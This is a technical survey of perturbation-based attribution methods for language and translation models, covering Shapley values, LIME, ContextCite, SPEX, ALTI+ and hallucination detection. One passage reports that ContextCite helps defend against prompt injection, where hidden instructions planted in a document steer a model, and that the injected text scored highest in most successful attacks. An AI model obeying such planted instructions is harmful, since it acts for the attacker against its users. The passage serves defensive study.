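Perturbation is arguably causal by construction. The analyst changes only the input between the two runs, so the edit caused the whole change in the quantity being explained. Gradients and attention weights offer no such guarantee. Miglani and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the model's actual outputs on changed inputs justify the scores.

A causal claim based on removing or replacing a token holds only for the specific edit and text tested. Replacing a token does not show the effect of deleting it, and the same edit may have a different effect in another prompt. If the edit also makes the sentence ungrammatical, the measured effect is still causal, but it combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the broken grammar. Labeling the result "the importance of *black*" in a heatmap is therefore broader than the experiment supports.

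### A fact stated twice

Even a perfectly natural deletion can give a misleading score when the prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose that a prompt mentions the dog's colour in two places and that either mention is enough for the model to write "noir". Let *f* be 1 if the model gets the colour right and 0 otherwise:

| Mentions kept | None | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
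| Output *f* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out removes one mention at a time from the complete prompt. The output stays at 1 in both cases, so each mention scores 0, even though removing both would lower the output by 1.

The Shapley value also considers what each mention would add if the other were absent. For *n* features in total, feature *i* gets

$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

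where *S* runs over all sets of other features and *f*(*S*) is the output when the prompt keeps only the features in *S*. With two mentions, the fraction is ½ for both possible sets. The first mention adds 1 to an empty prompt and 0 to a prompt that already has the second, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The second gets the same, and the scores add up to the full change in the output.

Repetition still dilutes the scores. Ten mentions would each get 0.1, so a word that appears once and raises the output by 0.2 would rank above all of them. Shapley scores also don't distinguish repetition from combination. If the model needed two clues together to answer, leave-one-out would give each clue 1, but the Shapley value would give each ½, the same as for two repeated mentions.

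### LIME and Kernel SHAP as regressions

The exact Shapley value requires the output for every subset of features, which for 30 tokens is about a billion runs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead removes random sets of features and fits a simple model to the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the altered text $x_z$ keeps feature *i* and 0 if it doesn't. With a linear model, LIME finds the weights that minimize

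$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,\,x_z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the feature's attribution score. *D* is a distance between the original and the altered text, so texts that keep more of the original count more. The penalty Ω discourages explanations that use many features.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, is a version of this regression that approximates Shapley values. It drops the penalty and, with |*z*| for the number of features kept, uses the weighting

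$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

With four features, a text that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one, so the fitted line must match the model exactly at these two points.

The weighting can change the scores. Suppose that the colour appears three times and any one mention is enough. Ordinary regression with equal weights on all eight subsets of the mentions gives each mention ¼, whereas Kernel SHAP gives each ⅓. Neither model fits well. Ordinary regression predicts an output of 1.25 for the full prompt, and Kernel SHAP predicts ⅓ for a prompt with one mention, but the actual output is 1 in both cases. Both methods summarize many interventions with an approximation, and the analyst can check how well it predicts the effects of new removals.

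### Choosing features and replacements in Captum

The software library Captum implements leave-one-out, Shapley sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP for text generators. In the version that Miglani and colleagues describe, the user can define a feature as anything from a single token to a whole sentence. For example, the user can fill the gaps in the template "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include" with "Dave", "Palm Coast", "FL", "lawyer" and "His", and supply a natural replacement for each, such as "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The user can also draw replacements from a list, such as one of common first names.

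Some features need to be changed together. Changing a city without its state can produce a mismatch such as "Seattle, Florida", and changing "Dave" without "His" can leave the wrong pronoun. Captum can treat such pairs as one feature. Grouping also solves the repetition problem if the user knows where the repetitions are, because two mentions of the dog's colour would then get a joint score of 1.

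Miglani and colleagues used Shapley sampling to attribute the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The software starts with the replacements, restores the original features in random order and averages the change that each one makes. The scores were:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
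| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

Miglani and colleagues describe these numbers as effects on probability, but a probability can't change by more than 1, and one of the numbers is 1.08. If the numbers are instead changes in log-probability, the library's default, "Palm Coast" made golf about three times as likely as its replacement did. The man's name and the pronoun both raised the score for golf and lowered it for cooking, which the researchers see as a possible bias. The table covers only one prompt, so it can suggest a bias but not establish one.

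They also treated each of four labelled film reviews as a feature in a prompt that asked the model to classify a fifth, positive review. All four examples made the correct answer less likely, and the only one labelled positive had the largest effect.

### ReAGent's replacement loop

Writing a template by hand is impractical for arbitrary text. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, use RoBERTa, an encoder-only model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, to supply the replacements. To explain why a decoder-only model predicted a token *y*, ReAGent starts with random scores and repeats these steps:

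1. Choose a random set *R* containing 30% of the input tokens.
2. Replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure the fall in the target's probability, $\Delta p = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_R)$.
4. Update a running score $\ell_i$ for every token:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i \pm \log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell)$$

The sign is plus for tokens in *R* and minus for the others. If the probability falls by 0.6, every replaced token gains 1.39 and every other token loses 1.39. One round isn't enough to tell which replaced token caused the fall, but over many random sets, important tokens gain more than unimportant ones. The loop ends when ReAGent can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and *y* is still among the model's three most likely predictions. Zhao and Shan ran the loop three times and averaged the results.

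This procedure can detect a repeated fact because some rounds replace both mentions, but at a 30% replacement rate, only about 9% of rounds do. RoBERTa may also fill a gap with the original word if the rest of the text makes it obvious, so that round doesn't test the word's effect. The final softmax makes all scores positive, even for tokens that counted against *y*.

Zhao and Shan tested the method on six GPT and OPT models, all released before 2023 and with at most 6.7 billion parameters. With RoBERTa's replacements, the loop took 108 to 364 rounds on average, depending on the model. It took 1,554 to 2,810 with random words of the same part of speech, and 3,126 to 4,878 with any random words. The loop needed far fewer rounds with plausible replacements to find a small set of tokens that preserved the prediction, but this does not make the scores more accurate.

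### ContextCite

When a model answers from a long document, the user often wants to know which sentences led to a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a linear model to random deletions of sentences, much as LIME does, and keep the model's original response fixed. For each run, the software keeps every sentence with a probability of one half and records the probability *p* of the statement. It then converts *p* to $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better. With $v_i = 1$ for a sentence that the run kept, the scores *w* minimize

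$$\sum_{\text{runs}} \Big(g(v) - b - \sum_i w_i v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The last term, the LASSO penalty, sets most weights to zero. This suits the task because few sentences usually matter for any one statement, and it lets the fit work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two of the sentences were mainly responsible for Llama-3 8B's answer. Removing both changed *g* by nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model was adequate.

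Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, with up to 1,000 examples from each, using Llama-3 8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the statement's log-probability fell after they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the summed scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradient norms, text similarity and leave-one-out, and up to 256 runs could improve it further. The prediction test favours ContextCite, as it later did AT2, because both methods learn from random deletions. In the test that deletes the highest-scoring sentences, leave-one-out is the best possible method for deleting one sentence, but it can miss groups of sentences that repeat each other.

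ContextCite's scores identify the parts of the input that led the model to make a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and draws a false conclusion, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, whereas a search for supporting evidence might return nothing. ContextCite is therefore useful against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document. The injected text had the highest score in more than 95% of the successful attacks that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried.

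Each new text needs its own deletions and regression. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' later method, AT2, is built on attention heads and avoids this by learning one set of coefficients for all texts.

### Models that return only text

Some commercial services return text without probabilities, so an analyst cannot measure how editing the prompt changes the probability of a fixed response. Comparing one response to the original prompt with one response to the edited prompt isn't enough, because a model that samples its output may respond differently to the same prompt.

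Rauba and colleagues therefore compare whole sets of responses. Their method replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and samples many responses to each version of the prompt. It converts the responses to vectors that represent their meaning and calculates the energy distance between the two sets:

$$E = 2\,\overline{d(y, y')} - \overline{d(y_1, y_2)} - \overline{d(y'_1, y'_2)}$$

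The first term is the average distance between a response to the original prompt and one to the edited prompt. The other two are the average distances between responses to the same prompt, so random variation cancels out. The result shows how sensitive the model's answers are to the edit in general, not why it gave one particular answer. In an example with requests for legal advice, the method flagged a person's name that should have been irrelevant. Rauba and colleagues did not compare the method with other attribution methods.

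In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate model on the service's past prompts and responses. This surrogate assigns each prompt–response pair an energy, a number that training lowers for real pairs and raises for mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that they have low energy when paired with a chosen response sentence and the rest of the prompt has high energy. The method uses 20,000 queries to the service for training and none afterward, while the version of LIME in the comparison used 1,000 for every prompt.

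To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B write biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model again with only the selected facts and then with only the others, and used a third model to judge whether the new text still implied the original sentence. The table gives the difference between the two results, which should be large:

| Method of selecting facts | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
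|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Matching words | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| The model's own rating | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| LIME without probabilities | 0.13 | 0.25 |

LIME did slightly better than the surrogate on both models, and Gemma's own ratings did better than LIME on Gemma. When Rezaee and colleagues measured the log-probability of the original sentence, simple word matching scored 0.73 on both models, while the surrogate scored 0.12 and 0.20. The task favors word matching because the biographies often repeat the facts verbatim.

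Rezaee and colleagues call their attribution observational. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to occur together in prompts and responses. A high score therefore shows that a prompt sentence fits the answer, but the model might have written the same answer without it.

### Interactions between tokens

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with the positive sentiment, although either word alone would make the sentence negative and only their combination is positive.

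SPEX gives scores to sets of features as well as to single ones. It writes the output as a sum over all sets *S*:

$$f(z) = \sum_S F(S)\,(-1)^{\text{number of features in } S \text{ that } z \text{ keeps}}$$

This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. It distinguishes the two cases to which the Shapley value gave identical scores:

| | *F*(no features) | *F*(first) | *F*(second) | *F*(both) |
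|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mention is enough | ¾ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Both clues are necessary | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

Only the constant and the pair's coefficient differ. The pair's coefficient is negative when the features are redundant and positive when they have an effect only together.

A text with *n* features has 2ⁿ such coefficients. SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few features, usually fewer than five. It removes features in planned patterns that combine the coefficients into a small number of sums. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, shifting the pattern changes the sum's sign in a way that reveals which features the coefficient involves. SPEX identifies these features using an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over a noisy line. At Kang and colleagues' settings, 1,000 features require roughly 38,000 altered inputs, far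 fewer than testing every possible set would require but far more than ContextCite needs.

SPEX was tested on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2 3B and on film reviews with DistilBERT, an encoder-only classifier. On long inputs, it predicted the effects of random removals up to 20% better than methods that don't model interactions. The ContextCite evaluation also used one of the datasets, HotpotQA, and a linear model did well there. The two results are compatible because a linear model can rank most deletions correctly and still miss cases in which the answer depends on combining two passages.

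*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by first fitting decision trees to the results of random removals. It relies on the fact that important combinations tend to contain smaller ones that also matter. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), ProxySPEX predicts the model's output about as well as SPEX with a tenth of the model calls. The same paper objects that people find complex combinations of words hard to interpret. It also questions comparing SPEX's results with human annotations on HotpotQA. The annotators marked a flat list of relevant evidence, so agreement with them cannot confirm that SPEX found the right combinations.

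## What changes in an encoder-decoder model?

A translation system of this kind reads the source with one network and writes the translation with another, so every generated word has two sets of attribution scores, one over the source and one over the prefix. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, note that most earlier work on translation models looked only at the source. The cost of this shows in the Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" that Sarti and colleagues attributed with a gradient method:

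| Generated word | Highest-scored source word | That word's share of the source scores | Prefix's share of source and prefix scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| verliest | loses | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| zijn | her | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The prefix had a much larger share in "zijn" ("his"), which the model wrote for "her", than in the other word. A map of the source alone doesn't show this difference, because on it each word has about half its score on the source word it translates. To tell whether the model followed the source or its own earlier words, a reader needs both sets of scores on the same scale.

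### Cross-attention reads mixed positions

The decoder receives the source sentence only through cross-attention to the encoder's output vectors $e_1, \dots, e_J$, each of which already holds information from the whole sentence. Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI, which traces contributions through the layers, to measure how much of an output vector came from the word at the same position. The share was only 41% in a six-layer German-English encoder and a little over 47% in the 12-layer encoder of the multilingual M2M-100.

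A cross-attention weight on position *j* is therefore not a weight on source word *j*. Suppose that, for "noir", the decoder takes 0.7 from the position of "black" and 0.3 from the position of "dog". If the vector at "black" is 40% "black" and 40% "dog", and the vector at "dog" is 10% "black" and 50% "dog", the words contribute

$$\text{black: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.31, \qquad \text{dog: } 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.43$$

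The ranking is the reverse of what the attention weights suggest.

The weights also can't measure how much the source contributes relative to the prefix. Softmax makes them add up to one over the source, even in a layer that takes almost everything from the residual connection, which carries the prefix. In practice, much of the weight in such a layer goes to the marker that ends the source sentence. Ferrando and colleagues found that, in almost every layer, this weight rose and fell with the residual connection's contribution. They conclude that the model attends to the marker to skip the source, much as decoder-only models use attention sinks.

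Speech systems have the same design, with audio as the source. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared cross-attention with saliency maps from feature attribution and found that it captured about 50% of the input's relevance. It captured 52% to 75% at best when they compared it with the saliency of the encoder's output instead. Mixing in the encoder therefore can't fully explain what cross-attention misses, because the second comparison excludes that mixing. Both comparisons use saliency maps as the standard, and those maps also have errors.

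### How each family reaches the source words

Backpropagation handles the two networks without any special treatment. If $g_j^{(l)}$ is the gradient that arrives at encoder output $e_j$ through the cross-attention of decoder layer *l*, the gradient for source word *i* is

$$\nabla_{x_i} f = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial e_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} \sum_l g_j^{(l)}$$

The inner sum collects what every decoder layer read from position *j*, and the outer sum undoes the mixing in the encoder.

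Relevance propagation sends relevance back along the same route as gradients. At each decoder layer, part of the relevance passes through cross-attention to the encoder's output. The software adds up these portions and propagates them back through the encoder. If the logit of "noir" is 9 and the portions add up to 5, the source words receive a total relevance of 5 and the prefix receives the remaining 4.

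Occlusion requires changing the input before it reaches the encoder, running the encoder again and keeping the prefix fixed. Blocking cross-attention to the position of "black" is a weaker intervention, because the encoder has already mixed information about the word into other positions.

Perturbation methods can also alter the whole source or the whole prefix at once. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) adds random noise to all source embeddings and measures how much the probability of the predicted word varies, then does the same with the prefix. This compares the two sides but does not score individual words, and sensitivity to noise may not match how much each side contributed.

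### Source and prefix shares under LRP

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, chose relevance propagation because it divides up a fixed total. If $R_t(x_i)$ and $R_t(y_j)$ are the relevances of source and prefix tokens at step *t*, rescaled so that the logit counts as 1, then

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i) + \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j) = 1$$

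The terms are proportions only if none is negative. With signed relevance, a logit of 9 might split into 12 for the source and −3 for the prefix, giving "shares" of 133% and −33%. Voita and colleagues used a rule that passes relevance only to inputs that raised a unit's value, so a source word that counted against the chosen token adds nothing to the source's share. They had also tried giving equal importance to negative contributions, but rejected this because the heatmaps did not seem reasonable to them. The shares therefore depend on a judgement about which heatmaps looked plausible.

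They trained standard Transformers on 1 to 30 million English-French sentence pairs and explained the logit of the top-ranked token at each step. Each average covers 1,000 sentence pairs that all have the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens.

The source's share falls as the translation grows, and it drops sharply at the marker that ends the translation. Both declines make sense because a long prefix determines much of what comes next, and the decision to stop depends on what the model has already written. Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated their source scores on fewer words.

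The end-of-sentence marker influenced the translation as a whole far more than any other source token. This is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that the marker contributes almost nothing in cross-attention despite its high weights. The results could both be true if the encoder copies information from the marker, such as the distance to the end of the sentence, to other positions. Alternatively, the two methods may simply disagree.

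During training, the source's share first fell while the scores became concentrated on fewer tokens. It then rose while the model drew on a broader context. In a long final stage, the share fell slightly as the model converged. By about 20,000 training batches, the choice of important tokens was close to final.

To study hallucinations, which are translations unrelated to the source, Voita and colleagues replaced the target prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source's share of the attribution dropped at every position, even when the false prefix was a single token. The source's remaining attribution was spread almost evenly across its words instead of concentrated on particular ones.

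One suspected cause is exposure bias. In ordinary training the model sees only correct prefixes, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this by having the model generate whole translations and penalizing the bad ones. Of the models compared, the one trained this way kept the highest source share after a random prefix. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share, while doing the same to the source words lowered it.

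These experiments show that a bad prefix can make a model rely less on the source, but a random prefix is not a natural hallucination. Changing the prefix also changes the token being explained. After an unrelated prefix, the top-ranked token may be one that continues the unrelated sentence, and the source should contribute little to it.

### ALTI+

ALTI+, by Ferrando and colleagues, extends ALTI to both the encoder and the decoder of a translation model. Within a decoder layer, the output of the cross-attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each encoder position and one from the residual connection. ALTI+ gives each vector a share according to how close it is to the sum. It then divides the residual's share among the prefix tokens in proportion to their shares in the preceding self-attention block. For example, if the encoder positions get 0.6 in total, the residual gets 0.4. If the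 prefix tokens "Le", "chien" and "est" had self-attention shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, they then receive 0.08, 0.20 and 0.12.

Let $C^{(l)}_{\text{enc}}$ and $C^{(l)}_{\text{pre}}$ be the tables of these shares for layer *l*, and $E$ the ALTI table for the whole encoder. The source scores build up from the lowest decoder layer:

$$R^{(1)} = C^{(1)}_{\text{enc}} E, \qquad R^{(l)} = C^{(l)}_{\text{pre}}\, R^{(l-1)} + C^{(l)}_{\text{enc}}\, E$$

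The first term in the second formula accounts for source information that is already in the decoder's vectors at prefix positions. If "est" passes on something about the dog that came from the encoder, that contribution is attributed to the source. The prefix scores are the product of the $C_{\text{pre}}$ tables alone, so even small contributions from the encoder add up over the layers. If every position in a six-layer decoder takes 20% from the encoder in each layer, the prefix keeps only $0.8^6$, or 26%.

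ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector, so like ALTI it has no explained quantity. Ferrando and colleagues list this as a limitation.

When they inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix and the translation collapsed, the source's share also fell sharply. In M2M-100, the source's share was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. They suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data affects the model much as a corrupted prefix does, but they did not test this.

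### Detecting hallucinated translations

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) applied the ALTI+ source share to hallucinations that a model had produced without any tampering. The model was a standard-size German-English Transformer. Other researchers had collected 3,415 of its translations that at least one of ten methods flagged as suspicious, and professional annotators judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. The annotators labelled some of these fully detached, meaning that the source supported nothing in the translation.

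Dale and colleagues added up the source scores for each generated token, averaged the totals over the translation and flagged the lowest averages. They compared this with the translation's average log-probability and with three external models. COMET-QE estimates translation quality, LaBSE measures whether two sentences in different languages are similar, and XNLI judges whether each sentence implies the other. In the table, AUC is the probability, in percent, that a hallucination looks more suspicious than another translation, and precision is the percentage of flagged translations that were hallucinations when the threshold was set to catch 90% of them:

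| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 93.5 | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 98.7 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 6.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.5 | 25.9 | 70.3 |
| XNLI | 90.9 | 98.7 | 24.1 | 60.4 |

For detecting fully detached translations, the source share was more than twice as precise as log-probability and about as good as the best external model. For hallucinations in general, it was no better than log-probability. Dale and colleagues think this is due to averaging, because a few invented words hardly lower the mean source share of a long sentence. All the precision figures would be far lower in ordinary use, because hallucinations are normally very rare but made up nearly a tenth of this preselected set.

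The source share can also help repair a translation. For each of 200 source sentences, Dale and colleagues generated alternative translations with some of the model's units randomly switched off, and kept the one with the highest source share. Annotators accepted 49% of these as correct, compared with 20% of the original translations. Selecting with COMET-QE instead gave 54%, and selecting with LaBSE gave 56%. The source share reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE did, but left more ordinary errors.

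Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They perturbed source sentences to provoke hallucinations, compared the token contributions with those in normal translations and used the differences to build a small detector. On annotated English-Chinese and German-English data, the detector beat classifiers based on quality estimation and on large pretrained models.

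This is good evidence that the total score for the source reflects a real property of the model. It is little evidence that the scores of individual words are right, because a method could get the total right and still divide it wrongly among the words.

### Tests against human word alignments

Translation offers an obvious way to check individual source scores. Bilingual annotators can mark which source word each target word translates, and a good map should presumably put its highest score there. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. If *A* is the set of links that a method proposes, *S* the links that annotators consider sure and *P* the possible ones, which include *S*, then

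$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

If there are four sure links and no other possible links, a method that proposes four links and gets three right has an error rate of 1 − 6/8, or 25%.

Three studies used the same German-English test set of 508 sentence pairs. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested gradients with and without SmoothGrad, the averaging over noisy copies of the input. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared attention weights with the norms of the weighted value vectors. Ferrando and colleagues tested the cross-attention shares from ALTI+. All three fed the model the human translation as its prefix. Their translation systems were not identical, so small differences between studies mean little:

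| Scores | Study | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | Ding and colleagues | 53.4 |
| Gradient norm type (mean absolute gradient) | Ding and colleagues | 51.1 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | Ding and colleagues | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input, signed | Ding and colleagues | 77.7 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | Ding and colleagues | 36.4 |
| Attention weights, best layer | Kobayashi and colleagues | 47.7 |
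| Vector norms, best layer | Kobayashi and colleagues | 41.4 |
| ALTI+ shares, layer 5 of 6 | Ferrando and colleagues | 38.8 |
| Attention weights, layer 2, word just read | Kobayashi and colleagues | 29.8 |
| Vector norms, layer 2, word just read | Kobayashi and colleagues | 25.0 |
| fast_align, a separate alignment program | Ding and colleagues | 28.4 |
| GIZA++, a separate alignment program | Ding and colleagues | 21.0 |

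Signed gradient times input did worst by a wide margin, as it did in Arras and colleagues' verb test, and smoothing halved its error. Ding and colleagues infer that a Transformer's output is so far from linear that the slope at a single point is a poor guide. They chose the noise level using 30 of the test sentences, which slightly favours the smoothed scores in this table, but the same level also worked well for the other languages they tried.

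Removing source words can also produce alignments. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed two methods, one of which measures how the prediction changes when a source word is missing. Both gave much better alignments than attention. The alignments were good for target words that depended mostly on the source and much worse for those that depended mostly on the prefix.

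In the rows marked "word just read", that word is the decoder's most recent input. When the decoder reads "est" and predicts "noir", its early layers attend to "is", the source of "est", and its later layers attend to "black". Kobayashi and colleagues got their best alignments by matching layer 2 to the word just read. Those alignments don't explain the next word, since a heatmap that used them to explain "noir" would highlight "is" instead of "black".

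GIZA++ has the lowest error rate in the table, even though it learns alignments from pairs of sentences and has no access to the translation model. Like a heatmap made with a bilingual dictionary, its alignments are plausible but don't show what the model used. A faithful map may even score worse. French adjectives agree in gender with their noun, so a model could rely on "dog" as well as "black" to choose "noir" over "noire", but an annotator would link "noir" only to "black". The test also leaves out the prefix and target words that translate nothing in the source. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using alignment as a benchmark for saliency because alignment is ambiguous, and suggest subject-verb agreement instead.

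### Can the top-scored words reproduce the prediction?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the human annotations with the model's own predictions. For each step, an attribution method selects the *k* highest-scored source words and the *k* highest-scored prefix words. A second, smaller network *Q* then learns to guess the word $\hat{y}$ that the translation model predicted, from the selected words *W* alone. The method's score is the perplexity of those guesses on new sentences:

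$$\exp\Big(\text{average of } -\log Q(\hat{y} \mid W)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that *Q* is as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely words. Li and colleagues trained three types of network for *Q* and kept the best result. They also tried hiding the unselected words from the translation model itself, but trusted this less because the model had never met such input in training. For a Transformer the perplexities were:

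| Method | Newly trained network | Translation model with words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the word | 5.5 | 54.3 |
| Gradient norm | 10.7 | 193.4 |
| Attention weights | 13.8 | 196.9 |
| Gradient times input | 119.5 | 13,400 |

Both versions rank the methods in the same order. Occlusion comes first, and signed gradient times input without smoothing is again far behind. The gap between gradient norm and attention is tiny when the model itself makes the guesses.

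Unlike alignment, this test covers every target word and includes the prefix, but it does not measure what the model relied on. A new network can learn to guess "noir" from "black" even if the translation model predicted it from "Le chien est", so a method can score well by selecting words that are informative about the prediction, whether or not the model used them. And because every method must select equally many words from the source and the prefix, the test can't show whether a method divides importance correctly between them.

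Some recent work also doesn't account for the prefix. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) trains a small encoder-decoder network, the Attributor, to predict attribution maps from a sentence and its translation. Each row of these maps is a distribution over source tokens that adds up to one, so a word the model generated from the source can have the same row as a word it generated from its own prefix.

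### The same translation in a decoder-only model

Suppose the user instead gives a model such as Llama the prompt "Translate into French: The dog is black." The instruction, the source and the prefix form one sequence, and a single softmax in each head distributes attention over all of it. More weight on the prefix therefore leaves less for the source, which can't happen in cross-attention because it covers only the source.

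That makes a balance between source and prefix easy to compute, but no easier to interpret. Suppose the position of "est" gives 0.5 of its attention to the first token, 0.1 to the instruction, 0.2 to the English sentence and 0.2 to the French prefix. The English sentence then gets half of the attention that goes to the source and prefix, but only a fifth of the total. An encoder-decoder model has far less text besides the source and the prefix, typically a language tag and the sentence markers, so its shares are not directly comparable with figures such as the 29% that Nguyen measured for generated tokens.

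An encoder also lets "dog" take in information from "black", which the causal mask in a decoder-only model prevents. The vector at the full stop can contain information from the whole sentence, so high attention to it may mean either that the model is using that information or that it is using the full stop as a sink.

In a decoder-only model, gradients and relevance propagation follow a single route down through one stack of layers, and the analyst adds up the scores for each stretch of text at the end. Occlusion needs more care, because deleting "black" from the prompt moves every later token one position earlier, including the French prefix, which would keep its positions in an encoder-decoder model.

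## How can a choice between tokens, or a whole passage, be explained?

Heatmaps for the logit, log-probability and probability of "noir" can differ because the three have different gradients. If $z_v$ is the logit of token *v*, $p_v$ its probability and *y* the generated token, then

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_v p_v\, \nabla (z_y - z_v), \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y\, \nabla \log p_y$$

The gradient of the logit, $\nabla z_y$, does not account for other tokens. The log-probability compares *y* with every token in the vocabulary and gives the most weight to the most likely competitors.

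The gradients of the probability and the log-probability point in the same direction, so the gradient norm ranks input tokens identically for both. Leave-one-out also gives both the same ranking, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers its logarithm most. Integrated gradients can rank the tokens differently because $p_y$ changes along the integration path. This is consistent with the low correlation Nguyen measured between the probability and log-probability attributions from integrated gradients.

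None of these quantities separates the different reasons for choosing a word. Suppose that a model translating "The dog is black." has written "Le chien est", and that its only candidates are "noir", "blanc" (white), "noire" (the feminine form of "noir") and "mange" (eats). Removing one word at a time gives these logits:

| Input | noir | blanc | noire | mange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
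| Without "black" | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Without "chien" | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Without "est" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The leave-one-out scores for six explained quantities are then:

| Removed word | Logit | Log-probability | Probability | noir − blanc | noir − noire | noir − mange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 3 | 1.24 | 0.65 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| chien | 2 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| est | 5 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

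With the logit, "est" ranks first because it raises the logits of all three adjectives. With the log-probability, "black" ranks first, but "chien" and "est" still receive some of the attribution. The last three columns show attributions for the difference between two logits. "Black" alone accounts for the choice of colour, and "chien", a masculine noun, alone accounts for the choice of gender. "Est" matters most for choosing an adjective over a verb.

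### Why this token instead of that one?

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed using such differences to explain language models. If *a* is the alternative token, the explained quantity is

$$f = z_y - z_a = \log \frac{p_y}{p_a}$$

It makes no difference whether the analyst subtracts logits or log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels. The contrastive versions of the two gradient methods are

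$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_a) \rVert_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_a)$$

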